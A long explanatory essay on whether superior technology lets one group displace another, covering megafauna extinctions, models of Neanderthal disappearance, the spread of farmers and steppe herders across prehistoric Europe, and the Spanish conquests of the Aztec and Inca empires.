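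Islands are a better test than continents because people reached many of them long after the last ice age. Stewart and colleagues found that almost all island studies attribute the extinctions to humans. The moa, giant flightless birds that lived only in New Zealand, are perhaps the clearest case.

Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand by canoe around the thirteenth century. They had tools of stone, bone and wood but no metal, and there can't have been many of them at first. The moa were extinct by about 600 years ago, perhaps two centuries after people arrived. The birds had survived repeated ice ages, and no comparable climate change coincided with their extinction. Because the interval was so short, the timing is much harder to dismiss as chance than it is in regions where people and animals overlapped for thousands of years.

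It is much clearer that settlers wiped out the moa than how they did it. They hunted moa, but they also burned forest and brought dogs and rats. Stewart and colleagues report growing interest in indirect pressures, particularly habitat loss, and in egg harvesting as another way humans could drive large birds to extinction. Taking eggs requires no weapons. The moa's extinction therefore shows that a small society without metal could eliminate large animals across a whole country, but it doesn't show that superior weapons made this possible.

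### How much the weapons mattered

Researchers disagree about how deadly Clovis points were. LAist's *Humans may not have hunted woolly mammoths to extinction* reports that Eren and his team fired points of different sizes into clay more than 200 times and concluded that the points were poor weapons against an elephant-sized animal. The archaeologist Todd Surovell, who spent seven years excavating a site where he believes hunters speared a mammoth, trusts the archaeological evidence more than the experiment. The tests are a rough guide at best, because clay has no hide or ribs and a hunter can choose where to aim and throw again. Popular Archaeology's *Origin of atlatl hunting in North America* (2026) describes another study, in which Eren and colleagues doubt that Clovis hunters had the atlatl, a stick that throws a spear with more force than an arm can.

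Humans with weak weapons may have been able to kill large animals because the animals didn't run away. Adult mammoths and ground sloths had no natural predators, and Potter points out that they would have had no learned fear of humans. This could also explain why Africa lost fewer large animals, since its animals had lived with human ancestors for millions of years and had time to adapt. Svenning and colleagues admit that nobody knows how the animals adapted. They also mention other possible explanations, such as diseases that kept human numbers down where people had lived longest.

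Fire was useful for hunting and could change a whole landscape. But fires can follow an extinction as well as cause one, because plants that large animals would have eaten build up as fuel. Svenning and colleagues link the loss of Australia's megafauna to more intense fires afterwards. They doubt that burning could be the main cause of the extinctions worldwide, because it wouldn't mainly affect the largest species. In Australia and New Guinea, where losses were heaviest, archaeologists have found no site with clear evidence that people killed one of the extinct animals.

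Svenning and colleagues think early human relatives may have contributed to extinctions of large animals before *Homo sapiens* existed, although other researchers blame climate. Africa's sabre-toothed cats disappeared more than a million years ago, and its largest plant-eaters were already becoming less diverse. The biggest tortoises vanished first in Africa and soon afterwards in mainland Eurasia, long before similar losses in Australia and the Americas. Early human relatives butchered some of these animals with simple stone tools and competed with the predators for meat.

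If that is correct, a modest lead could do serious damage over a very long time. Yet earlier humans, including Neanderthals, hunted large animals capably without causing extinctions on the later scale. Svenning and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater numbers and changing culture of *Homo sapiens*. That culture included better weapons, but also skill in tracking animals, working together and living in unfamiliar country. Large numbers of people also meant that hunting continued when a herd needed time to recover. The evidence isn't enough to separate the effect of better weapons from the effect of everything else these hunters knew.

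The animals couldn't copy any of this, and their fate came to depend on what people wanted from them. Wild aurochs died out, but their domesticated descendants, cattle, are now among the most abundant large mammals on Earth. Since the early 1960s, Europe's wolf population has increased more than eighteenfold and its bison population more than 160-fold. Svenning and colleagues attribute these increases to people's growing tolerance of large animals.

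## Modern humans and Neanderthals

Neanderthals were much more evenly matched with modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) than mammoths were. They made stone tools, hunted large animals and lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread through the same regions. *Neandertal Demise* (Villa and Roebroeks, 2014) reviews the usual explanation, that modern humans had better weapons and better ways of getting food. If this is right, Neanderthals disappeared because modern humans had better technology, even though Neanderthals had technology of their own.

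### Arrival, overlap and disappearance

The earliest modern humans known from Europe lived about 54,000 years ago at Grotte Mandrin, a cave in France's Rhône valley. According to *The three waves*, they arrived within a year of the cave's previous Neanderthal occupants, but they didn't stay. Five later layers contain Neanderthal tools and teeth.

Modern humans began to spread more widely about 47,000 years ago. They and Neanderthals then both lived in Europe for at least 5,000 years, according to Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*. They didn't necessarily live in the same areas at the same time. Radiocarbon dates for bone tools suggest that they never overlapped in Belgium. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* reports that Neanderthals survived in southern Iberia until about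 36,000 years ago, in areas that modern humans hadn't yet settled.

Some early modern humans died out too. Sümer and colleagues sequenced DNA from six people who lived at Ranis, in Germany, about 45,000 years ago. A woman from Zlatý kůň in Czechia, 230 km away, was a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of two of them. Finding relatives so far apart suggests a tiny population, which the team estimates at about 300 breeding people. They left no detectable descendants, and neither did the individuals from two other early sites, Ust'-Ishim in Siberia and Oase in Romania.

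According to *Hominin Variability and Evolutionary Relationships at Guattari Cave*, relatives of the people who lived at Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria contributed to later Asian populations. But whatever advantages modern humans had over Neanderthals did not save every small group of modern humans.

### When the two groups interbred

People outside Africa today get about 2–3% of their ancestry from Neanderthals. The child of a mixed couple inherits whole Neanderthal chromosomes, which break into shorter stretches as they are reshuffled with others in each later generation. Sümer and colleagues used the length of these stretches to date the mixing:

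1. The stretches in the Ranis and Zlatý kůň genomes imply that the mixing happened 56 to 98 generations before these people lived.
2. At 29 years per generation, that is about 1,600 to 2,800 years.
3. The best-preserved Ranis individual lived between 43,400 and 46,580 years ago, so the mixing happened about 45,000 to 49,000 years ago.

Earlier estimates were much less precise. *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating* reports one that ran from 37,000 to 86,000 years ago. The new range is narrow because the Ranis people lived so soon after the mixing.

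Many of their stretches of Neanderthal DNA match those in people alive today, so both groups probably got them from the same period of mixing. The ancestors of all living non-Africans must therefore still have formed one connected population at that time. The people who lived at Mandrin several thousand years earlier either came from a separate migration or belonged to a branch that had already split off.

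### Whether the bow made a difference

Laure Metz and colleagues argued in 2023 that small stone points from the modern human layer at Mandrin were arrowheads. Sahle, Hutchings and colleagues (2013) explain in *Earliest Stone-Tipped Projectiles from the Ethiopian Rift Date to >279,000 Years Ago* that weapons thrown or shot from a distance let hunters take a wider range of animals with less risk from dangerous prey. Archers might therefore have fed more children than spear hunters on the same land, even if they never shot at Neanderthals.

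It's hard to show that a small stone point came from an arrow, because the wood and string have usually rotted away. *Terminal ballistic analysis of impact fractures reveals the use of spearthrower* (Coppe, Taipale and Rots, 2023) warns that stone points alone rarely reveal which weapon launched them. Researchers have also disagreed about who made the points. *From Neandertals to modern humans* treats small points from Mandrin as a sign that Neanderthals had projectile weapons before modern humans arrived.

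Recent finds strengthen the case for a difference in weapons. In *Arrow heads at Obi-Rakhmat (Uzbekistan) 80 ka ago?*, Plisson, Kharevich and colleagues (2025) report possible arrowheads about 80,000 years old. They say that Neanderthal weapon points were large and no different from points used for butchery, while sets of small, purpose-made points are known only from modern human sites. In *Homo sapiens could have hunted with bow and arrow*, Kitagawa, Tejero and colleagues (2025) argue that archery was possible from the start of the early Upper Palaeolithic, when modern humans replaced Neanderthals.

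If the Mandrin people had bows, the bows weren't enough to keep them in the valley. Nobody knows why they left. A group as small as the one at Ranis could have failed after a few bad winters, without Neanderthals driving it out. If archery is 80,000 years old, it existed for some 40,000 years before the Neanderthals disappeared. Small groups may have lost the bow and reinvented it, as Henrich's model of cumulative culture would predict for a difficult craft, but it would then have been an unreliable advantage.

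### A smaller group that wins by competition

Researchers have built several mathematical models of how Neanderthals could have disappeared. In *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (2016), Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki consider how a smaller population with a more advanced culture could replace a larger one.

The basic logic of competition works as follows. Suppose that a region can feed 1,000 people of either kind. Each modern human reduces the Neanderthals' food supply as much as 1.2 extra Neanderthals would, while each Neanderthal reduces the modern humans' supply only as much as 0.8 extra modern humans would. Now 20 modern humans arrive among 1,000 Neanderthals:

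- The demand on the modern humans' food is 20 + 0.8 × 1,000 = 820. This is below 1,000, so their numbers grow.
- The demand on the Neanderthals' food is 1,000 + 1.2 × 20 = 1,024. This is above 1,000, so their numbers shrink.

The same imbalance continues until there are 1,000 modern humans and no Neanderthals. The newcomers win despite being outnumbered fifty to one at first, unless bad luck kills off the first 20.

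This works only if the two groups competed for the same food. They probably did, since Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, found that they used similar environments. The larger problem is that the invented figures of 1.2 and 0.8 already give modern humans the advantage. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, list Gilpin's model among several that assume modern humans were superior and so predict Neanderthal extinction. Such models show that superiority could have been enough to cause the extinction, but not that modern humans were superior.

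### Migration without any advantage

Feldman also helped to build a model in which neither side is better at anything. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, set it up like this:

1. Europe has room for a fixed number of bands, all of them Neanderthal at the start. Africa is full of modern human bands.
2. At each step, one band dies out at random and a copy of another random band takes its place.
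3. Occasionally a band from Africa arrives and has the same chance as any other of filling the gap.

If migration runs only into Europe and continues for long enough, modern humans always end up with the whole continent, because more bands will arrive if the first ones die out, while no Neanderthals are left to return if theirs do. If bands can move in both directions at the same rate, the larger population's advantage is roughly the square of the size ratio. A population ten times larger is nearly 100 times as likely to replace the other as to be replaced.

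Replacement by chance would be slow, so Kolodny and Feldman checked whether there was enough time for it. They assumed that Europe had 5,000 people in bands of 50 and that the two species coexisted for 12,000 years. Chance could explain the replacement if each territory changed hands at least about once every 500 years. By the same calculation, an overlap of only 5,000 years would require a change about every 200 years. That rate is still within the range recorded for traditional societies, although those records come from larger, settled groups.

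Small advantages wouldn't change the outcome much, because chance outweighs them in small populations. Even slightly superior Neanderthals would probably have been replaced eventually. But the model assumes a large African population that keeps sending out migrants. If better tools or food supported that population, technology could still have been an indirect cause of their replacement.

### Small numbers and bad luck

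Vaesen and colleagues simulate a Neanderthal population person by person, with no modern humans present. They base birth and death rates largely on those of living hunter-gatherers, so their Neanderthals are as capable as modern humans. Left alone, this population grows by about 0.8% a year.

They then add the problems of small populations. Inbreeding alone, at levels seen in modern humans, threatened only populations that started with 50 people. Allee effects, the difficulties that come with low numbers, did more damage. People may struggle to find a mate, for example. The share of women who give birth in a year is

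E = 0.33 × N/(N + A)

where *N* is the population and *A* is the strength of the effect. With 1,000 people and an *A* of 301, about 25% of women give birth each year instead of 33%. That means one birth every four years rather than every three, and all ten simulated populations died out within 10,000 years. As *N* falls, the birth rate falls further, which speeds up the decline. With an *A* of 200, or a birth every 3.6 years, at least one of the ten died out.

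Average gaps between births among living hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so a gap of four years is realistic. But nobody has measured *A* for Neanderthals, and they had already survived in small numbers for hundreds of thousands of years. Vaesen and colleagues reply that a run of bad luck everywhere at once is rare but will happen eventually. That doesn't explain why it happened just after modern humans arrived. The researchers suggest that modern humans settled between Neanderthal bands and cut them off from each other, which wouldn't have required better tools.

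### Dilution by newcomers

In the last of the four models, Neanderthals disappear through interbreeding with modern humans. In *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025) model Neanderthal tribes that small numbers of modern humans repeatedly join. They assume that the tribes stay the same size, everyone mates at random, ancestry doesn't affect survival and the supply of newcomers never runs out.

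If newcomers replace a fraction *m* of the breeding adults in each round, the Neanderthal share of the tribe's genes after *j* rounds is

q = (1 − m)^j

With *m* at 3%, the share falls to 0.5% after about 174 rounds. At one round per century, that takes about 17,400 years. Amadei and colleagues find that fractions between 0.8% and 8% would almost completely replace Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years. These periods are longer than the minimum overlap in Europe, but the two species had also met in the Levant much earlier.

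### Evidence that could separate the models

Dilution makes the clearest prediction, that late Neanderthals should have carried plenty of recent modern human DNA. In *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (2026), Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues looked for this DNA in ten late Neanderthals. Recent mixing should have left several stretches longer than one centimorgan, a unit of genetic distance, but the longest they found was 0.41 centimorgans. None of the 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years with suitable DNA has recent modern human ancestry. By contrast, all 13 modern humans with sequenced genomes who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago have Neanderthal ancestry.

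Amadei and colleagues acknowledged that earlier genomes seemed to conflict with their model, and suggested that those genomes came from isolated groups that had not mixed with modern humans. That explanation is now harder to accept. If half of all late Neanderthals had recent modern human ancestry, the chance that none of 16 independent samples would show it is about 1 in 65,000. But the samples aren't independent, since many come from neighbouring Belgian caves, so mixing could have been common elsewhere. The children of mixed couples may also have grown up mainly among modern humans.

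The same genomes are evidence against inbreeding as the main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance. Harmful mutations didn't build up over time, and the best-preserved Belgian genome shows no sign of recent mating between close relatives. Long stretches in which both copies of the DNA match, a sign that the parents shared ancestry, made up 7.0% of the genome of a late Neanderthal from Croatia, compared with 5.2% and 7.2% in the two best-preserved modern humans studied by Sümer and colleagues. None of this rules out Allee effects. Evidence that Neanderthal births were becoming less frequent before modern humans arrived would support them.

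Dates could help show whether modern humans replaced Neanderthals by chance or because they were superior. Kolodny and Feldman point out that, under random replacement, modern humans might become common in a region and then decline, which would be very unlikely if they had a strong advantage. Mandrin and Ranis aren't sufficient evidence of this, because even a superior group can die out by chance while it's tiny. Researchers would need to find a region where modern humans were numerous and still declined.

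If better technology drove modern humans' expansion, it should also appear along their route from Africa before the Neanderthals disappeared. Kolodny and Feldman see no clear trail of such technology, and say that the two species' tools in the Levant were indistinguishable just before the replacement. They suggest that the later burst of art and new tools in Europe may have resulted from the encounter between the species rather than caused the replacement. But bows and other wooden equipment could be missing from the archaeological record, so confirmed arrowheads along the route would considerably strengthen the case for technology.

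### Extinction and absorption

The disappearance of the Neanderthals is weak evidence that superior technology or intelligence removes a rival. Modern humans may have had better weapons, but the known facts can also be explained without them. *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* reports growing agreement that demography was the main factor. The evidence best supports the view that a larger population, reinforced by repeated migration, replaced a small and scattered one. Technology may have helped that larger population grow, but nobody has shown how much.

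Different groups of Neanderthals met different ends. An absorbed group stops existing separately but has descendants among the people who replaced it, while an extinct group has none. According to *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, Neanderthals may have supplied 6–10% of the mixed population's ancestry at first, before natural selection removed many of their genes within 10 to 20 generations. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues conclude that most of this mixing happened outside northwestern Europe, so the last Neanderthals of Belgium may have left few descendants or none.

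Both outcomes count as displacement. Billions of people now carry some Neanderthal DNA, but no Neanderthal community survived to hold territory or pass on its way of life.

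## Farmers, herders and hunter-gatherers in prehistoric Europe

Farming began to spread into Europe from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, about 8,600 years ago. Most of the hunter-gatherers, or foragers, who already lived in Europe left few descendants. Both groups were *Homo sapiens*, so species differences don't complicate this case as they do that of the Neanderthals. The foragers could also have copied the new technology.

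The farmers' main advantage was their numbers, since the same land could support more farmers than foragers. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, compared simulations with the DNA of 67 prehistoric people and inferred that the farmers' effective population, roughly the number of people who passed on their genes, was about five times that of the foragers. Farmers didn't necessarily live better. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, note that researchers associate the change to farming with poorer nutrition and more disease.

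### How ancient DNA measures replacement

*Ancient DNA*, genetic material recovered from old remains, can show whether people descended from the earlier inhabitants of a place. Researchers look for genetic variants that were more common in one group than in another. Suppose that 80% of the farmers' chromosomes carried a certain variant, but only 20% of the foragers' did. If 68% of chromosomes in a later population carry it, the farmers' share of that population's ancestry, *f*, satisfies

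0.8f + 0.2(1 − f) = 0.68

which makes *f* 80%. A single variant can mislead, because variants also become more or less common by chance, so researchers combine hundreds of thousands. They can also trace men and women separately, since fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons and mothers pass mitochondrial DNA to all their children.

A high figure for replacement can result from a massacre or from peaceful mixing. If 100 foragers and 500 farmers shared a valley and their descendants mixed freely, the later population would have 83% farmer ancestry without any violent deaths.

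Most of the estimates below come from three studies. Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024), in *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, sequenced DNA from 100 skeletons spanning 7,300 years. *The Beaker phenomenon and the genomic transformation of northwest Europe* (2018) used DNA from 400 people and estimated that about 90% of Britain's ancestry changed. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, revised that figure using DNA from 112 people from the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany.

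| Place | Years ago | Newcomers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of Europe | 8,500 to 6,000 | Farmers | 70–100% of ancestry replaced |
| Denmark | 5,900 | Farmers | Local forager ancestry below about 10% |
| Denmark | 4,600 | People of steppe descent | Local farmer ancestry 3–18% |
| Rhine–Meuse wetlands | 4,500 | People of steppe descent | 82–87% of ancestry replaced |
| Britain | 4,500 | People of steppe descent | 90–100% of ancestry replaced |

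### The wave of advance

In the 1970s, Albert Ammerman and Luigi Cavalli-Sforza explained the farmers' spread with a model borrowed from population biology. Nobody in the model plans a migration. Farming families at the frontier have many children, some of whom settle a short distance away, in any direction, and have children of their own. The farmed area therefore expands at a steady speed, which follows from the rates of growth and movement:

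1. Let *N* be the number of farmers per square kilometre, *r* their growth rate when land is plentiful, *K* the highest density the land can support and *D* their rate of dispersal. Along a line of distance *x*, *N* changes over time according to ∂N/∂t = D ∂²N/∂x² + rN(1 − N/K). The first term on the right represents movement and the second represents births minus deaths.
2. Farmers are scarce at the very edge, so *N*/*K* is almost zero and growth is simply *rN*.
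3. Suppose that their density there falls off exponentially with distance, in proportion to e^(−k(x − vt)), where *v* is the speed of the front and *k* is how steeply it thins out. Putting this into the equation gives v = Dk + r/k.
4. The lowest possible speed occurs when *k* is √(r/D). A population that starts in a limited area settles to this speed:

v = 2√(rD)

With growth of 2% a year (*r* = 0.02) and dispersal of 15 square kilometres a year, the front moves at 2√0.3, or about 1.1 km a year. Those two rates are only illustrative, but the result falls within the archaeological estimate of an average speed of 0.6 to 1.3 km a year. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) produced that estimate by comparing the ages of 735 early farming sites with their distances from possible origins in the Near East.

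The simple formula leaves out the years that children spend with their parents before moving, a delay that slows the front. Pinhasi and colleagues include this delay and use growth rates of about 3% a year, which gives a predicted speed of 0.6 to 1.1 km a year. Fort (2015), in *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition across different regions*, warns that the simple formula can be badly wrong for human populations.

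The formula for the front's speed doesn't include the density *K*, so land that could feed ten times as many farmers wouldn't make the front move any faster if growth and dispersal stayed the same. Density matters more behind the front, where a large farming population can outnumber the foragers and take up the land they need.

The farming frontier advanced 1.1 km a year on average, so a forager who lived for 50 years would have seen it move only about 55 km. Farming took more than 3,000 years to reach north-west Europe. The speed varied widely by region. *Bayesian inference for a wavefront model of the Neolithisation of Europe* (2012) cites estimates of up to 5 km a year along the Danube and Rhine and 10 km a year on the Mediterranean coast. Tsoupas and colleagues could reproduce the spread through central Europe only by including occasional moves of hundreds of kilometres.

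### Whether foragers learned to farm

A steady front could also have formed if foragers had copied their neighbours. Fort tried to use the speed of the spread to distinguish copying from migration. Farming spread slowly in northern Europe, and he concluded that foragers there had learned it from farmers. The Danish DNA has since shown that migrants brought farming to Denmark. The spread may instead have been slow because northern farmers had fewer surviving children. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* puts the speed in Scandinavia at 0.44 to 0.66 km a year and finds that lower population growth can account for it. In the simple formula, cutting the growth rate to a quarter halves the speed.

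LaPolice and colleagues simulated farmers and foragers across a map of Europe. Within realistic limits, the rate at which foragers learned farming hardly changed how fast farming spread, but it greatly affected ancestry. When a forager switches to farming, the descendants are farmers with forager ancestry, and their numbers grow as fast as other farmers'. The simulations best matched the DNA of 618 early Europeans when only about one farmer in 1,000 converted a forager each year. A rate just over three times as high would have left farmer ancestry below 50% across most of the simulated area.

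That estimate assumes that farmers and foragers never had children together. If they did, even fewer foragers learning to farm would be enough to explain the evidence. So foragers rarely became farmers, although many lived near farms for centuries. We can't tell from the DNA whether they didn't want to farm, couldn't get land and animals, or were kept out by the farmers.

### Where foragers held on

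Farming stopped short of Denmark for about 1,000 years. Allentoft and colleagues call the delay a mystery, but suggest that rich coastal waters supported a dense population of foragers who may have known how to defend their territory. Competition from such foragers slows the farmers' advance in Aoki's *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic* (2020). A change in climate may also have made farming possible further north, though studies disagree.

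When farmers arrived in Denmark, ancestry, diet and vegetation all changed abruptly. These farmers had 10–35% forager ancestry, mostly from foragers their ancestors had met elsewhere. But a man buried at Dragsholm had forager ancestry and a farmer's diet and grave goods, so at least one local person had joined the newcomers. Allentoft and colleagues don't know how the rest of the foragers disappeared.

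In the wetlands and river valleys around the lower Rhine and Meuse, people kept about 50% forager ancestry until roughly 4,500 years ago, some 3,000 years longer than in most of Europe. They grew some crops but still relied heavily on hunting, fishing and gathering. Olalde and colleagues analysed the Y chromosomes of 43 men from this period and found that all had lineages already common among foragers, while 50 of 71 mitochondrial lineages came from farmers. The most plausible explanation is that forager communities took in women from farming communities, who may have brought knowledge of farming.

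Further east, foragers had even more success. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* describes a boundary from the Black Sea to the Baltic, east of which ancestry changed little while farmers were replacing foragers in the west. *The genetic prehistory of the Baltic Sea region* reports that foragers on the eastern Baltic coast didn't mix with central European farmers until a different people arrived from the steppe.

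Farming didn't give the same advantage everywhere. It could support many more people on fertile soil, but the gain was probably much smaller in a marsh full of fish and birds, where foragers could adopt the parts of farming they found useful and keep their own way of life.

### Herders from the steppe

The next great migration began about 5,000 years ago on the grasslands north of the Black and Caspian seas. Its best-known source is the Yamnaya, a herding people. Their ancestry spread across most of Europe within about 1,000 years, largely through the Corded Ware and Bell Beaker peoples, whom archaeologists named after their pottery.

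In Denmark, newcomers replaced the farmers about 1,000 years after those farmers had replaced the foragers. The newcomers had 60–85% steppe ancestry, and most of the rest came from farmers further east. The change in Britain was at least as great. Olalde and colleagues estimate that people from the Rhine–Meuse region supplied about 92% of ancestry there by the Early Bronze Age, and that earlier British farmers supplied at most 8%. The British farmers of the time cremated their dead, which destroys DNA, so we don't know how long the two groups lived side by side.

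Pottery styles can spread without migration. In the Rhine–Meuse wetlands, one woman from a settlement that used Corded Ware pots had no steppe ancestry, and two other people had only a little. A few centuries later, the Bell Beaker people there had mostly steppe-related ancestry, with 13–18% from the older local population. Their relatives then carried this mixture, including its unusually large forager component, to Britain.

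More food is a less convincing explanation for this second expansion, because the people already living in Denmark and Britain were farmers too. Chemical measurements of Danish bones show no clear change in diet when steppe ancestry arrived, although the newcomers cleared more land for permanent pasture.

### Horses, plague, violence and family ties

People with steppe ancestry seem to have reached Denmark and Britain before travel by horse became widespread. *Widespread horse-based mobility arose around 2200 bce in Eurasia* (Librado, Tressières and colleagues, 2024) dates that change to about 4,200 years ago, some 400 years after people with steppe ancestry arrived in Denmark. An earlier genetic study, *The origins and spread of domestic horses from the Western Eurasian steppes*, found that the Yamnaya didn't spread their horses far beyond the animals' native range. Many archaeologists used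 to think that horses gave the steppe people their advantage, and *Early Pastoral Economies and Herding Transitions in Eastern Eurasia* traces many accounts of these migrations to the belief that people were riding by about 5,000 years ago.

This evidence makes mounted conquest unlikely, but some Yamnaya may still have ridden. *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding* argues that they did, and that horses of little direct use in battle could still have helped them manage large herds and keep in touch over long distances. Horses could therefore have helped the population grow on the steppe even if people did not migrate to Denmark on horseback.

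Disease may have weakened the farmers before the newcomers came. *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* (Seersholm, Sjögren and colleagues, 2024) shows that plague repeatedly struck Scandinavian farmers. Allentoft and colleagues also point to signs of falling populations and to forest regrowth across much of Europe after about 5,000 years ago. If the land was emptier, the newcomers would have needed less of an advantage to take it over.

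But plague can explain the replacement only if it harmed the farmers more than the steppe people, as smallpox later harmed the peoples of the Americas more than the Spanish. That difference is far from certain. *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* reports plague on the steppe as well, and *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500 years ago* found it in 18 of 46 foragers in Siberia. A positive test shows only that a person was infected, so researchers would also need to know how many people died on each side.

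There was certainly violence at the time of the steppe expansion, and Allentoft and colleagues cite archaeological evidence of it from Denmark and elsewhere. But Tsoupas and colleagues mention massacre sites and mass graves in central Europe from about 2,000 years earlier, so a massacre isn't by itself a sign of invasion.

Social customs may also have mattered. According to *The return of the Beaker Folk*, a single male lineage from the steppe dominated among the Bell Beaker people of central Europe. Perhaps men from a few families inherited more wealth and had more surviving sons. But *The Beaker Complex in Britain and Europe* rules out a migration to Britain by men alone. In Orkney, off northern Scotland, newcomers replaced much of the population, but *Ancient DNA at the edge of the world* found that the older male lineages survived. Marriage and inheritance customs probably differed from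 place to place, though DNA can show only their effects.

Several modest advantages could have combined to produce such large changes. Suppose that newcomers are 10% of a region's population and their numbers grow 1% a year faster than the locals'. They would make up 90% after about 440 years, when the ratio of newcomers to locals has grown 81-fold (e^(0.01t) = 81). Larger herds, fewer deaths from plague, earlier marriage or repeated raids could each create a difference in growth of that size and leave much the same mixture of ancestry.

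## The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

The Spanish conquests were much faster than the spread of farming and steppe ancestry across Europe, which took many centuries. The Spaniards overthrew the Aztec empire in Mexico in little more than two years, and they captured the Inca ruler the day after they reached him. Each empire had millions of subjects, while the first invaders numbered in the hundreds.

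People who took part in the conquests left written accounts, but according to HistoryNet, the conquistadors exaggerated their deeds and the odds against them because they wanted land and money from the Spanish crown.

### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

*Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (Hassig 2016) gives the main dates and numbers. Hernán Cortés sailed from Cuba in February 1519 with about 450 men. He defied the island's governor by founding a settlement at Vera Cruz and marching inland with about 300 of his men. In September he met the army of Tlaxcala, an independent confederacy at war with the Aztecs. After three weeks he had lost more than 45 men and had almost no food left, but the Tlaxcalans then made an alliance with him. In November he entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which stood on an island in a lake.

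The following April, Pánfilo de Narváez landed with orders from the governor to bring Cortés back. Cortés went to the coast, defeated him largely through bribery, and took over his men. Meanwhile, the Spaniards he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred thousands of unarmed people at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned in June, but the Aztecs trapped him in his quarters. He lost more than 860 Spaniards as he fled the city, and fewer than 500 escaped with him.

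Smallpox, which had arrived with Narváez's expedition, reached the area in October. Cortés came back with a much larger army of allies and attacked the capital in May 1521. Its last ruler, Cuauhtemoc, surrendered on 13 August.

| Confrontation | Spaniards | Native allies | Smallpox | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala, September 1519 | About 300 | 40–50 warriors | Not yet | Stalemate, close to defeat |
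| Tenochtitlan, June 1520 | About 1,300 | At least 2,000 | Not yet | Heavy defeat |
| Tenochtitlan, May to August 1521 | About 900 | 60,000–75,000 | Yes | Aztec surrender |

The number of allies is uncertain. In Hassig's account, only 40 or 50 warriors from the coastal city of Cempoala marched with Cortés to Tlaxcala, while *La guerra de Tlaxcala* (Navarrete Linares, 2019) puts the number of allies at several thousand. Either way, the Spaniards had steel, guns and horses all three times but won only once.

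### Peru, 1532 to 1572

The Inca empire was even larger. According to Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* (2025), about 100,000 ethnic Incas ruled 8 to 10 million people, from southern Colombia to northern Chile. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* describes how Francisco Pizarro and 168 Spaniards ambushed the emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca on 16 November 1532, massacred his guards and took him prisoner. Time's *Guns, Germs and Steel by Jared Diamond* (2011) reports that Atahualpa's men outnumbered Pizarro's 476 to one, which implies an army of about 80,000.

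Pizarro held Atahualpa for eight months, collected a roomful of gold as ransom and then killed him. As AI Impacts recounts, the Spaniards took the capital, Cuzco, with help from some of the Inca generals and ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. In 1536 Manco rebelled. He destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake Cuzco, and his support dwindled. The Spaniards then fought a civil war, but the last Inca stronghold, at Vilcabamba, still fell in 1572.

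### The story of the white gods

*Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) finds no meaningful evidence that a prophecy of the god Quetzalcoatl's return existed before the conquest. The prophecy is part of a popular story in which the Aztecs barely resisted because they took Cortés for Quetzalcoatl, who had promised to return from the east that year.

Cortés's letters are the only surviving account certainly written at the time by someone who was there, and he never claims in them that anyone took him for a god. His former chaplain, who had never crossed the Atlantic, published the idea in 1552. The full story of the god Quetzalcoatl's return first appears in the 1560s, in the Florentine Codex, a history that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with Indigenous students. In the codex, people had already mistaken another explorer for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, which undermines the claim that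 Cortés happened to arrive in the year the god was expected.

The Aztecs did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". But the word could also mean a powerful, unpredictable being or a person who played a god in a ceremony. The Spaniards came from no city the Aztecs knew and held no rank they recognised, so no ordinary name fitted them. Sahagún's students came from the old Aztec elite, and Townsend suggests the story of omens and prophecy helped them explain why their families had failed to stop the invasion.

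The Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, was an experienced king and treated the Spaniards as a military problem. He had the coast watched after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, sent painters to record Cortés's men, horses and boats, and apparently tried at least twice to have the Spaniards killed on the road. Townsend thinks he let them into the capital because a battle with heavy losses nearby would have encouraged his subjects to revolt.

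### Steel, horses, guns and ships

The biologist Jared Diamond attributed the conquests to guns, germs, and steel in his 1997 book of that name. Townsend adopts his account of the origins of Spain's technological lead. People in Eurasia had protein-rich crops such as wheat and peas much earlier than people in Mexico had useful maize, so they had longer to develop the technology that comes with large farming populations, and the difference had nothing to do with intelligence.

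Townsend considers Spain's technological lead decisive. On open ground, Spanish armour stopped most arrows, while Spanish crossbow bolts and shot went straight through their opponents' cotton armour. A few riders with lances could break up a crowd of attackers or seize food from a village.

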